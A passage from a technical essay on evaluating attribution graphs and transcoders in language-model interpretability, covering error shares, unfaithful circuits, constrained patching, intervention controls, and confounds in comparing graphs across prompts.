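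No input to this model produces an error, so measuring the error on every possible prompt wouldn't reveal the difference, but an intervention would. If all the inputs are 1 and a researcher forces $u$ to 0, $v$ also falls to 0 in the original model, while in the CLT $F$ still writes 1 to $v$.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange, Dearstyne and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this type of failure in a toy model with true-or-false inputs, where the real computation was known. It found that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can rewrite multi-step circuits as sums of one-step circuits that match the model's behavior. The result shows that CLT training can favor such rewrites, but a toy model can't show how often they occur in CLTs for language models.

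Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers in this way. Like them, Ameisen and colleagues' CLT has to match the output of every layer. The researchers hope that this requirement, together with training on varied text, will keep the replacement's mechanisms close to the original's. But a transcoder can also get the mechanism wrong within a single layer, especially on inputs that the training text repeats many times.

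For example, suppose an MLP outputs the absolute values of two numbers, $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$. On most training inputs only one of the numbers is nonzero, and it lies between −1 and 1. The exception is the input $(1, 1)$, which appears very often. The transcoder may use only one feature at a time. Four features are enough for the ordinary inputs, one for each number and sign. For the frequent input, it can add a fifth:

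$$z = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2), \qquad \text{decoder vector } (0.5,\ 0.5)$$

This feature is inactive on all the ordinary inputs. On $(1, 1)$ its activation is 2, the largest of any feature, and its output is exactly the correct $(1, 1)$, so the graph for this input has no error. The graph shows both inputs contributing equally to both outputs, but in the MLP $x_2$ has no effect on the first output. If $x_1$ falls to 0.9, the MLP's output becomes $(0.9,\ 1)$ but the transcoder's becomes $(0.9,\ 0.9)$. The transcoder has memorized the answer for $(1, 1)$, and in a language model one might expect the same for text that recurs word for word, such as a software license.

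Testing the method on behavior whose mechanism is already known lets researchers compare the graph with the right answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this. Draye and colleagues describe it as a replication of the "greater-than" mechanism, which a model uses to pick a number larger than one mentioned earlier. Such a replication is better evidence of faithfulness than a high replacement score, but only for the mechanism it covers. Comparing numbers is a simple task, so it might not expose the kind of shortcut suspected in the Copenhagen graph.

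### Pruned neurons as a rival to transcoders

Toy models show that error and faithfulness can come apart. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski looked for the same thing in real models in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by comparing transcoders with the models' own neurons. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in a layer, usually 32, 64 or 128, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units. The output $y$ of these few neurons is a poor reconstruction (on Gemma 3 4B, its FVU is above 1), so they trained a linear correction for each layer:

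$$\hat{y} = W y + b$$

Neither approach was better on every measure:

| Measure | Better result |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of the replacement model | Neurons with the linear correction |
| FVU | Transcoders |
| Replacement score at 10–100 active units per token | Gemma Scope transcoders, but not TopK transcoders |
| Similarity to the MLP's local behavior in late layers | Neurons |
| Detecting 113 general categories of text | Neurons, by a small margin |
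| Features for specific two-word phrases | Transcoders |

The first three rows are the most important for an error budget. Graphs built from neurons have a larger error share than those built from Gemma Scope transcoders, yet a replacement model made of corrected neurons predicts the original model's output better, so error share and prediction quality rank the two methods in opposite order. Shabalin and Piotrowski group the replacement score with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, and use KL divergence and top-token agreement to judge how well the replacement works as a whole.

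The KL divergence comparison isn't entirely fair, though. The correction was trained to reduce KL divergence as well as FVU, while the transcoders were evaluated without further training. With the same training, the transcoders might catch up. The neurons did badly on both measures without the correction, as Ameisen and colleagues had found.

Comparing the neuron versions with each other avoids this problem, because all the corrections had the same training objective. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added a direct connection from the MLP's input and an extra term for each neuron, FVU fell but KL divergence didn't improve. Evidently, some reductions in reconstruction error make no difference to the model's predictions. According to their appendix, the versions with the direct connection had lower FVU than the transcoders, so the neurons' disadvantage in the table applies to the plain linear correction.

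### Which features respond as the MLP does

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether transcoders respond to small changes in the same way as the MLP. The Jacobian of an MLP at a given input is the matrix of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. For a transcoder, it is a sum over the active features,

$$J_{\text{TC}} = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^\top$$

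where $e_f$ is the feature's encoder vector and $d_f$ its decoder vector. They measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian, treating each matrix as one long vector. In the absolute-value example, the two matrices at $(1, 1)$ are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and their similarity is 0.71, even though the reconstruction error is zero.

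At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Shabalin and Piotrowski then separated the transcoder's "neuron features", whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single neuron, from its other features. The similarity was still about 0.3 with only the neuron features, but about 0.05 with only the others. The results were much the same at other layers and in the larger Gemma models, except in the last few layers, where the other features did somewhat better.

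A similarity of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds, because an MLP's Jacobian combines the effects of thousands of neurons and no sum of a few dozen terms can match it fully. In late layers, the pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders, and their score was already most of the maximum possible with that number of terms.

Neuron features also have an inherent advantage in this test. The MLP's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each neuron, and a feature that copies a neuron reproduces one of those terms. But a feature that represented a real combination of many neurons should still match part of the sum, and the other features mostly did not. The test covers only very small changes, so those other features might predict the effects of larger changes better. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they didn't test this.

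Their other evidence against the remaining features is mixed. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values and checked which features appeared in both. With TopK transcoders of 256,000 features, about 20,400 features recurred, including 12,600 neuron features. This suggests that most features that don't match a neuron depend on the starting values. But with JumpReLU, which the Gemma Scope transcoders also use, about 67,000 features recurred, and only 13,000 were neuron features. Many features that don't match a neuron are therefore reproducible, and Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open what these features represent.

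An experiment on addition in Llama 3.1 8B raises a similar doubt. Earlier work had traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream and subtracted their contributions, which lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 features that closely match a neuron lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard those 24 as artifacts of incomplete training.

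Testing the 24 features alone wasn't enough to show that they are artifacts. Once the 63 neuron features were gone, removing these 24 as well caused a further drop of 45 percentage points. They may act as a backup that matters only when the main features are missing, or the combined removal may push the model past a threshold.

Most of this work used per-layer transcoders, but one preliminary result comes from two open CLTs. The more a feature in these CLTs wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron (correlations between −0.59 and −0.93). Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. Their interpretation fits the Copenhagen example, but a feature might also not resemble any single neuron because it correctly represents something the model repeats over many layers.

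### Ranking methods and prompts by error share

Given these results, the error share is a poor basis for choosing between different kinds of replacement model. It is safer for comparing versions of the same kind, but even then a better score doesn't guarantee a more faithful model. Larger dictionaries improve the graph scores, but in Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests, larger CLTs were no more faithful than smaller ones.

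Comparisons across model sizes have a similar problem. In graphs for the Gemma 3 family, the median replacement score fell from 0.62 for the 1B model to 0.49 for the 27B model, so the error share rose from 0.38 to 0.51. Yet more of the late-layer features in the larger model's graphs had a clear counterpart in the model, because the proportion of neuron features among the late-layer nodes rose from 46% to 70%.

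Shabalin and Piotrowski did not rank individual prompts, so the implications of their work for single prompts are less certain. With the same transcoder, a prompt with an error share of 0.2 has more of its influence traced than one with 0.5, but it might depend mainly on features whose local behavior differs from the MLP's. This mismatch is a greater concern for explanations that rely on early layers, where neuron features were much rarer and made up at most a third of the nodes. The Jacobian comparison works on a single input, so a researcher can run it for the layers and positions on the proposed path.

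Researchers still have a reason to use transcoders instead of neurons, because transcoders represent specific concepts much better. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the unit that best detected each phrase and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. This text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for the Gemma Scope transcoder and in none for the same model's neurons. The advantage depends on training, since the figure was only 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder for Qwen 3 4B.

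Transcoder features can also be easier to read. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colors in general, and the third to words that sound like "red" or "Ted". A TopK transcoder has features that combine these neurons and respond only to "red". Those features are more useful than the neurons for working out what a graph means, even if the model itself has no single unit for "red".

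### What a small error share establishes

A small error share means that, given the recorded attention patterns, most of the influence in the graph leads back to the prompt through features the researcher can inspect. If the signed edges also show little cancellation, a large untraced MLP contribution is unlikely to have produced the answer. On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, for example, this would be evidence against the idea that an MLP supplied the name from memory in a way the transcoder missed.

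A small error share on the main path is a reason to test the graph's proposed mechanism, because a failed test is then better evidence that the mechanism is wrong. When the share is large, a failed test is hard to interpret, because the untraced part of the path might be responsible for the failure.

A small error share is better evidence of where an answer's content came from than of why the model gave that answer. For the question about World War II, a small error share would support the claim that the model took the letter "B" from the list of options, but not the claim that it selected "B" using the fact that the war ended in 1945.

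## Which interventions test the traced mechanism on the same prompt?

To test an attribution graph, a researcher picks a feature or supernode, changes its contribution while the original model processes the same prompt, and checks whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Unlike the removal tests, these interventions act on features rather than error terms.

### Constrained patching

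Features belong to the transcoder, and the original model has no switch for turning one off. A researcher can only change the MLP outputs by the amount that the feature contributes to them. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), one feature contributes to the outputs of many layers. Ameisen and colleagues handle this with constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the MLP outputs $y^\ell$, the attention patterns and the feature's activation $a$.
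2. Choose a factor $M$ for the activation and a range of layers. A factor of 0 removes the feature, and −1 reverses it.
3. At every layer in the range, change the recorded MLP output to $y^\ell + (M-1)\,a\,d^\ell$, where $d^\ell$ is the feature's decoder vector for that layer.
4. Hold these outputs fixed and let the model compute everything after the range normally, with the attention patterns kept at their recorded values.
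5. Compare later features and the logits with their values in the first run.

A simpler method would be to add the change at each layer while the model runs, but this can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 1 to some direction in the residual stream at layer 1 and another 1 at layer 2, for a total of 2. In the original model, the MLP at layer 2 produces its 1 by copying the 1 from layer 1. If a researcher subtracts 1 at layer 1, the layer 2 MLP's output also falls to 0. Subtracting 1 again at layer 2 brings the total to −1, so the intervention has removed 3 from a feature that contributed 2. Over many layers the excess can become large.

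Constrained patching avoids this because layer 2 doesn't recompute its output. The researcher subtracts 1 from each of the two recorded outputs, and the total is exactly 0.

The disadvantage of constrained patching is that an intervention's effects can't spread within the patched range. If the patch covers layers 1 to 5 and weakens a feature at layer 3, the MLP outputs at layers 3 to 5 can't change in response because they are already fixed. Iterative patching allows a limited response. It recalculates the transcoder's features layer by layer within the range, then puts the resulting residual stream back into the model at the end. But it repeatedly encodes and decodes features, so errors build up. It also uses the replacement model to compute effects within the range, when the replacement model's predictions of those effects are what is being tested. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer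 constrained patching for checking a graph.

### Why direct edges almost always pass

Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the output's logit. B has a total input of 4, of which 3 comes from A. C has a total input of 5, of which 2 comes from B and none directly from A. B and C are active whenever their input is above 0. If the researcher removes A, the graph predicts that B will fall from 4 to 1. B's contribution to C should then fall in proportion, from 2 to 0.5, and C should fall from 5 to 3.5.

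The drop in B hardly tests the edge from A to B, because the patch repeats the steps used to calculate that edge. It subtracts the same decoder vectors, sends them through the same frozen attention patterns and measures the result with the same encoder vector. If the range covers every layer between A and B, the measured drop and the calculated edge have to agree. With a shorter range, the MLPs in between can change the result somewhat, but Ameisen and colleagues still describe direct edges as "nearly forced to be confirmed".

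The drop in C is a real test because B exists only in the transcoder. A fall in B's activation means only that the residual stream now points less in the direction of B's encoder vector. C will fall to 3.5 only if the model's own MLP responds to that change by writing less of what B writes. If C stays at 5, either the MLP doesn't work the way B does, or another part of the model made up for the loss. Ameisen and colleagues mention that components inactive on the original prompt could become active and dampen the effect.

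The range must therefore end before B's layer. Otherwise, the MLP that should respond to the loss of A has a fixed output, and the test can fail even though the graph is right. If A also has a direct edge to C, part of the drop in C is forced too. The researcher can read that part from the graph and count only the rest as evidence for the path through B.

### The acronym prompt

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" by setting every feature in one supernode to −1 times its original value. This changes the features' contribution by twice as much as removing them would.

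Suppressing the features for each word also suppressed the features for saying its first letter. This was almost certain in advance because direct edges connect the two sets of features. The more informative results are that suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" features, which combine the first two letters, and that the "DAG" logit fell.

The graph can also be used to predict how the effect on the logit changes with the patch's end layer. The "Analytics" features mostly act on the logit through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are all in layer 13 or later. If the patch starts at layer 1 and its end layer is moved upwards, the effect should level off before layer 13, because by then the patch includes most of what "Analytics" contributes to those features. The effect should then shrink as the patch begins to hold constant the outputs of layers that would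 have responded. Comparing this predicted curve with the measured one is a much stricter test than looking only at the largest effect.

The role of the "say _A" supernode was harder to confirm. Suppressing it at a factor of −1 had only a minor effect on the logit, and Ameisen and colleagues had to use −5 to see a clear one. They point out that "say _A" contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and that it influences the logit through "say DA_". The graph shows both facts, so a weak effect at −1 is consistent with it. But a factor of −5 changes the MLP outputs by six times the feature's whole contribution. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the connection, but gives little evidence of how much "say _A" contributed to the answer on this prompt. Reports of the result at −5 should also include the result at −1.

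Ameisen and colleagues often need negative factors, and they suspect this is because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. Transcoder errors could be one reason. Suppose the model's signal for the letter D has a strength of 3, with 2 from known features and 1 from error nodes. Setting the features to 0 leaves a signal of 1, which may be enough for the model to give the same answer. A factor of −0.5 turns the features' contribution into −1, which cancels the 1 from the error nodes. On a prompt with a large error share, setting features to 0 should therefore have a weaker effect. The factor needed to change the answer gives a rough idea of how much of the signal is outside the supernode.

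### Adding 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the other path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for sums near 92. The two paths combine to give 95.

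This graph predicts what should stay the same as well as what should change. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for a final 6 or a final 9, the rest of the last-digit path weakened, but the features for sums near 92 stayed mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size weakened their own path and left the last-digit path unaffected. If the perturbations had simply disrupted the model, both paths should have weakened each time.

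With the final-6 features reversed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, reversing the final-9 features should make the model add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues say such numerology should be taken with "a grain of salt".

The graph predicted that the tens digit would stay the same and that the 5 would lose support, but not which digit would replace the 5. One result suggested that the model uses the remaining digit twice, but the other result contradicted this. If the replacement were chosen at random from the other nine digits, at least one of two predictions of the replacement digit would be correct about 21% of the time. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the paths are separate, but poor evidence for any account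 of how the model arrived at 98.

Two further interventions tested later steps. Reversing the feature for the pair 6 and 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, while reversing the feature for sums ending in 95 spread them more widely. If the 6 and 9 feature supplies only the last digit, the model should still have an approximate sum without it, which fits the narrow spread.

### How well graphs predict the effects of interventions

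To estimate how often such predictions come true, Ameisen and colleagues again removed features one at a time on 20 prompts, but measured the relative change in every later feature instead of the change in the output. Each patch covered the feature's own layer and the next two. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, averaged 0.72. In the three graphs they plotted, few pairs had a large assigned influence but no measured effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

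A correlation of 0.72 means that influence is a useful guide to which features affect which others, but it is weaker evidence for a mechanism than it seems, for two reasons. Influence has no sign, so Ameisen and colleagues compared it with the absolute size of each change, and an effect opposite to the one in the graph would still have counted as agreement. They also included pairs with a direct edge, whose effects are nearly guaranteed. A researcher studying one prompt could repeat the calculation for pairs connected only through other features, to test how well that prompt's graph predicts indirect effects.

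In a second experiment, Ameisen and colleagues tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same change in the local replacement model and the original model, at a single token position and with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. They changed an earlier feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random direction to it. They consider changing an earlier feature the most realistic of the three.

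One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The two figures fit together. If two vectors have the same length, their squared difference relative to that length is

$$\frac{\|p-q\|^2}{\|p\|^2} = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

which is 0.4 when the cosine is 0.8. The responses could therefore have been about equally large at this point but roughly 37 degrees apart. For the largest CLT, the similarity ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the layer and the type of change.

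The discrepancies in direction grew gradually in later layers, while those in size became enormous, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause the difference in size, because the local replacement model can't rescale the residual stream when a change makes it larger or smaller. Per-layer transcoders did about as well as CLTs on direction. Their normalized error was lower one layer after the change, but it accumulated slightly faster after several layers in the largest transcoders.

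The direct effects of an intervention are easy to predict but provide little evidence for the traced mechanism. Knock-on effects are the ones worth testing, but the graph's predictions about them become less accurate with every layer. It is reasonable to predict the size of an effect a few layers after the intervention, but only the direction of effects many layers later.

### Why coarse tests succeed anyway

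Despite these discrepancies, Ameisen and colleagues found that most interventions in their case studies worked as expected. They call this validation "very coarse" because they usually perturbed whole supernodes and checked only whether later features and logits moved in the right direction.

The direction of the effect is easier to predict when perturbing a group of features than a single feature, because errors in the individual predictions partly cancel. Suppose the graph predicts that each of six features will lower a logit by 0.5, and that each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single feature would move the logit in the wrong direction about 16% of the time. For the whole group, the predicted drop is 3 and the standard deviation of the error is 1.2, so the direction would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The logit could still move in the predicted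 direction even if the predictions for one or two features in the group were badly wrong.

The test for direction is also lenient, because a response can be five times too small and still count as a success. A graph can therefore correctly show which groups of features support an answer and still show the wrong steps connecting them.

### The researcher's choices

Ameisen and colleagues also chose the patch's end layer after seeing the results. In the acronym experiments, they used the end layer that suppressed the logit most for each supernode. Varying the end layer is reasonable because a range that ends too early misses part of the feature's contribution, and one that ends too late prevents the model from responding. But picking the largest effect also makes a wrong graph look better. If suppressing an irrelevant supernode changed the logit by a random amount at each end layer, with an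 average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the largest drop among ten independent layers would average about 0.3. If the researcher also tried five strengths at each layer, and all fifty results were independent, the largest drop would average about 0.45. Results from neighboring layers are similar in practice, so the inflation is smaller, but it always favors the graph.

Birardi and Paulo provide a measure of how much such choices can matter. In their swaps between states, a success meant that Gemma-2-2B's continuation contained the first part of the new state's capital. By default they swapped three groups of features (for the city, the state and the capital) and amplified the new state's features with a strength of 20. They then allowed themselves to choose a different strength or a different combination of groups for each of the 2,450 pairs of states:

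| What they could choose for each pair | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.4% |
| Strength | 43.1% |
| Combination of groups | 69.8% |
| Both | 72.8% |

Every row uses the same features and model. The best single combination for all pairs (state and capital, without the city) succeeded for 43.6% of them, so much of the increase to 69.8% came from choosing a combination separately for each pair. The higher figures measure how often some version of the swap works, while the lower figures are more relevant to whether the graph predicted what would work.

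The choice of groups can itself be informative. Birardi and Paulo suggest that the city features mainly represent the model's input, while the state and capital features represent the output it should produce. This could explain why leaving out the city helps, but a researcher who wants to use this as evidence has to predict the effect for new prompts.

Someone with a single prompt has far fewer results to average over, so it is even more important to fix these choices beforehand. The graph itself can settle several of them:

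- *Layers.* The range can end just before the layer of the first feature whose response is in question.
- *Strength.* The researcher can use factors of 0 and −1 in every experiment and report any stronger ones separately, as a curve.
- *Grouping.* A written rule can decide which features belong to a supernode. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, counted a feature as representing a planned word if it was active at the last position and either promoted that word or had it in five of its ten most activating texts.

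If the intervention's strength or range needs tuning, the researcher can tune it on paraphrases of the prompt and then run the test once on the original.

The prediction should also include a size. The researcher can estimate it by applying the same patch in the local replacement model and recording the change in each later feature and in the logit. If the local replacement model predicts that C will fall by 30% and it falls by 28% in the original model, this is much better evidence than confirming a predicted drop of unspecified size. The researcher should also write down what ought to stay the same. On the Michael Jordan prompt, the graph has one path for "sport" and another for "Michael Jordan". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either path had a large effect on "basketball" but a comparatively small effect on the other path, as expected if the two are parallel.

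### What a matched control changes

Even a prediction made in advance can come true for the wrong reason, because changing any large set of features might have a similar effect. Friedman and Song tested this with features they had selected by editing a fact in Gemma-2-2B. Features that became active after the edit should promote the new answer, and those that became inactive should have supported the old one.

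They ran two separate tests using constrained patching in the unedited model. In the first, they switched on features from the first group and measured how far the new answer's logit rose. In the second, they suppressed features from the second group and measured how far the old answer's logit fell. For comparison, they patched the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph, by their activation, or at random. Each set could use its own best strength and end layer, so the effect sizes are optimistic, but the selected features had no advantage over the comparison sets in this tuning.

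The table gives the results for 24 edits, using the top 5% of the selected features. The values are changes in the answer's centered logit, which is its logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. The filtered rows use only features whose change in activation was larger than 99% of the changes on neighborhood prompts, where the edit should have had no effect.

| Test | Selected features | Features with most influence |
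|---|---|---|
| Raising the new answer | 9.98 | 5.90 |
| Raising the new answer, filtered | 8.16 | 4.94 |
| Suppressing the old answer | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Suppressing the old answer, filtered | −24.8 | −35.3 |

The selected features show a clear advantage over an equal number of high-influence features only when they raise the new answer. Suppression has an effect four times as large, but the high-influence features had almost the same effect, and a larger one after filtering. In a related comparison on 12 edits without the filter, the selected features also raised the new answer more on 9 to 11 of the edits, depending on how many features were patched.

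Whether an intervention looks successful also depends on the control. The selected features moved the answers substantially more than random features or those with the highest activation, so with only these controls both tests would have looked like successes. The comparison with high-influence features is stricter because it tests whether the selection adds anything to what the graph already shows. This comparison is limited here because, as Friedman and Song note, their selected features overlap heavily with the most influential ones, and sets that share many features tend to have similar effects. To test a proposed path in an ordinary attribution graph, a researcher could use high-influence features from outside the path as the control.

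Random control features also need to be matched to the labeled features. Birardi and Paulo drew theirs from the same layers, in the same numbers, and excluded any that belonged to a relevant supernode. For state capitals, the random sets redirected the answer in only 0.7% of pairs, compared with 72.8% for the labeled features. A set of high-influence features with about the same total influence redirected it in 4.2%. The labeled features could use the best of seven combinations and the random sets only the best of three draws, but this can hardly explain the gap. The controls also need the same search for a good intervention strength. On questions about company founders, that search raised the success rate of random sets from 1.5% to 7.6%.

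In three of their four domains, Birardi and Paulo also found that random sets suppressed the original answer more than the labeled features did, but the random sets rarely produced the intended new answer. This fits Friedman and Song's results. Many interventions can make a model lose an answer, including general disruption, but few can make it give a particular different answer. If the acronym graph is right, replacing the "Analytics" features with those for another word, such as "Systems", should push the model towards an acronym with S in the second position. That would be better evidence than another drop in the "DAG" logit.

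### Repeating the test with attention unfrozen

Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during constrained patching, so the test matches the graph's assumptions. In normal operation, suppressing a feature could also change where later heads attend. This could strengthen the effect, or cancel it if the heads attend to other positions that carry the same information.

Running the test with attention frozen and again with it unfrozen separates these possibilities. It could also check Ameisen and colleagues' suspicion that "National" affects the acronym mainly through attention patterns. If they are right, suppressing the features for "National" should have little effect with attention frozen and noticeably more with it unfrozen. If the effect is small in both cases, the model probably makes little use of "National" at this point.

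Birardi and Paulo left attention unfrozen in all their swaps, even though their graphs treat it as fixed. They argue that this makes a success stronger evidence, since fewer of the effects are forced. The mismatch may also explain some of their failures. When an intervention works with attention frozen and fails with it unfrozen, the traced path may be real but too limited to predict what the whole model does.

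### Deciding in advance what a claim requires

An intervention can succeed without supporting the claim a researcher wants to make. Hanna and Ameisen ran into this problem when studying whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. Earlier studies had often treated the ability to predict a future word from a model's activations as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen instead require two causal conditions. The model must have a representation of the planned word that causes it both to produce that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads up to it (backward planning).

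They illustrate why both are necessary with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably have written "is" anyway, so it did not choose that word to lead up to "Austin".

Hanna and Ameisen tested the second condition with prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that is going to output "accountant" should first output "an". In the graphs, features for "accountant" activate features that promote "an". They set the planning features to zero on prompts that the model got right, and raised them to five times their activation on prompts that it got wrong. Zeroing the features made the correct article less likely and boosting them made it more likely, but almost only when that article was "an". The model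 may not need to plan for the more common "a". Zeroing random features occasionally did harm too, but boosting them never helped.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features raise the logit for "an" directly, without activating any intermediate features. They boosted the planning features again while freezing all the other features, which blocks indirect effects. Boosting now did harm as often as good, so the direct effect can't explain the earlier benefit, and the intermediate features in the graph probably matter. A researcher can test the same path with both this method and the opposite one, which checks whether C responds when A changes.

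With rhyming couplets, only one of the conditions held. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line, with a factor of −3, and added those for a different rhyme at 7 times their usual activation, having found both strengths by manual search. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they rhymed about 60% of the time without intervention. This result supports the view that the models plan rhymes ahead.

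To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the new one, then had the model complete each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had prepared for that rhyme, it should have produced it more often from the new line. It produced the rhyme about equally often from both, so the earlier words that the intervention had changed did not make the new rhyme more likely.

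## Can graphs from different prompts be compared when their error shares differ?

Some researchers build attribution graphs for two groups of prompts, such as questions a model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly, and look for differences in the graphs' shape. If the transcoder reconstructs one group worse than the other, that group's graphs can look shallower or more fragmented even when the model computes the same way on both. The error share is then a confound, and the researchers may attribute its effect to the model's reasoning.

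### The same mechanism traced twice

Suppose a model answers a question about a common subject and one about a rare subject using the same three steps. The subject's token activates A, A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the answer's logit. The token also contributes to the logit directly through attention. The transcoder has features for all three steps on the common subject but lacks one for B on the rare subject, so whatever the MLP writes at that step ends up in an error node. After scaling, the inputs are:

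| Node | Common subject | Rare subject |
|---|---|---|
| A | token 1.0 | token 1.0 |
| B | A 0.9, errors 0.1 | no feature |
| C | B 0.9, errors 0.1 | errors 1.0 |
| Output | C 0.7, token 0.2, errors 0.1 | C 0.7, token 0.2, errors 0.1 |

For the common subject, the replacement score is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.767$, so the error share is 0.233. For the rare subject, only the direct edge connects the token to the output, and the error share is 0.8. The longest path from token to output falls from four edges to one. A no longer influences the output, so pruning removes it. Without the direct edge, the unpruned graph would split into two pieces, one with the token and A and the other with C and the output.

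The model took the same steps both times, but a researcher who looked only at the shapes of the graphs might conclude that it took a shortcut on the rare subject.

Errors add up over longer paths, so a prompt that really needs more steps can have a larger error share even if the transcoder handles every step equally well. A difference in error share can therefore be either a cause or a result of a difference in path length.

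### Comparing correct and incorrect answers

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether graphs reveal mistakes in a model's written reasoning. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset step by step, and labeled each step correct or incorrect. For each step, they built a graph with per-layer transcoders, pruned it, and reduced it to a list of numbers such as the count of active features, the average influence and the density of connections. A classifier then predicted from these numbers whether the step was correct.

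*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to lines of code that Gemma-2-2B-IT wrote in Python, Java and C++. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, the probability that it rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the best result from methods that use the model's output probabilities or activations without building a graph.

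| Study | Task | Graph classifier | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Boolean | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| | Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| | Word problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |
| He and colleagues | Python | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| | Java | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| | C++ | 72.2% | 59.1% |

The graphs contain information about correctness that the other methods miss. But a classifier can use any difference between the groups, including a difference in how well the transcoder works.

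Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, make more specific claims about the shape of graphs. They studied systems that search for relevant documents and add them to the model's prompt. Using LLaMA-3 8B Instruct, they compared 500 graphs from correct answers with 500 from incorrect answers for each of three question-answering datasets. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths, more connections per token and fewer isolated groups of nodes, and their influence was less concentrated on a single node. A larger share of their activity was in the middle layers, roughly 8 to 18. They conclude that correct answers come from deeper and better integrated reasoning, while incorrect ones rely on superficial matches between the question and the documents.

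The invented example produces these same differences without any change in reasoning. A gap in the middle layers could also arise this way. The Qwen transcoder of Zhuo and colleagues reconstructed the middle layers worst, so a group with more errors there might appear to use those layers less. But Guo and colleagues used a different model, whose transcoders might have different weaknesses.

### What the studies report about errors

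Guo and colleagues never mention error nodes or reconstruction quality. They sum the contributions of all features at each token and draw edges between tokens. If this sum leaves out the errors, a badly reconstructed token loses connections to the tokens around it. If it includes them, the token still loses incoming connections, because error nodes have no inputs. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the fragmentation in the incorrect group comes from the transcoder.

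The other two studies keep error nodes. Zhao and colleagues omit them from the list of node types in their main text, but their appendix includes the total and mean influence of error nodes among the classifier's inputs. He and colleagues give their classifier the same two numbers, plus the count of error nodes left after pruning. Neither study reports the error share separately for correct and incorrect steps in its text or tables, though both plot the distributions of five selected graph measures for each group.

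The classifiers could therefore be relying partly on the error share itself. When Zhao and colleagues removed one family of inputs at a time on the arithmetic task, removing the family that includes error influence lowered AUROC the most, from 92.5% to 88.3%. That family also contains feature activations and the number of features in each layer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the error nodes contributed.

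He and colleagues interpret error influence as a property of the model. They define a ratio that compares the total weight of edges from error nodes with the total weight of edges from features,

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{u \in \text{errors}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}{\sum_{u \in \text{features}} \sum_v |w_{uv}|}$$

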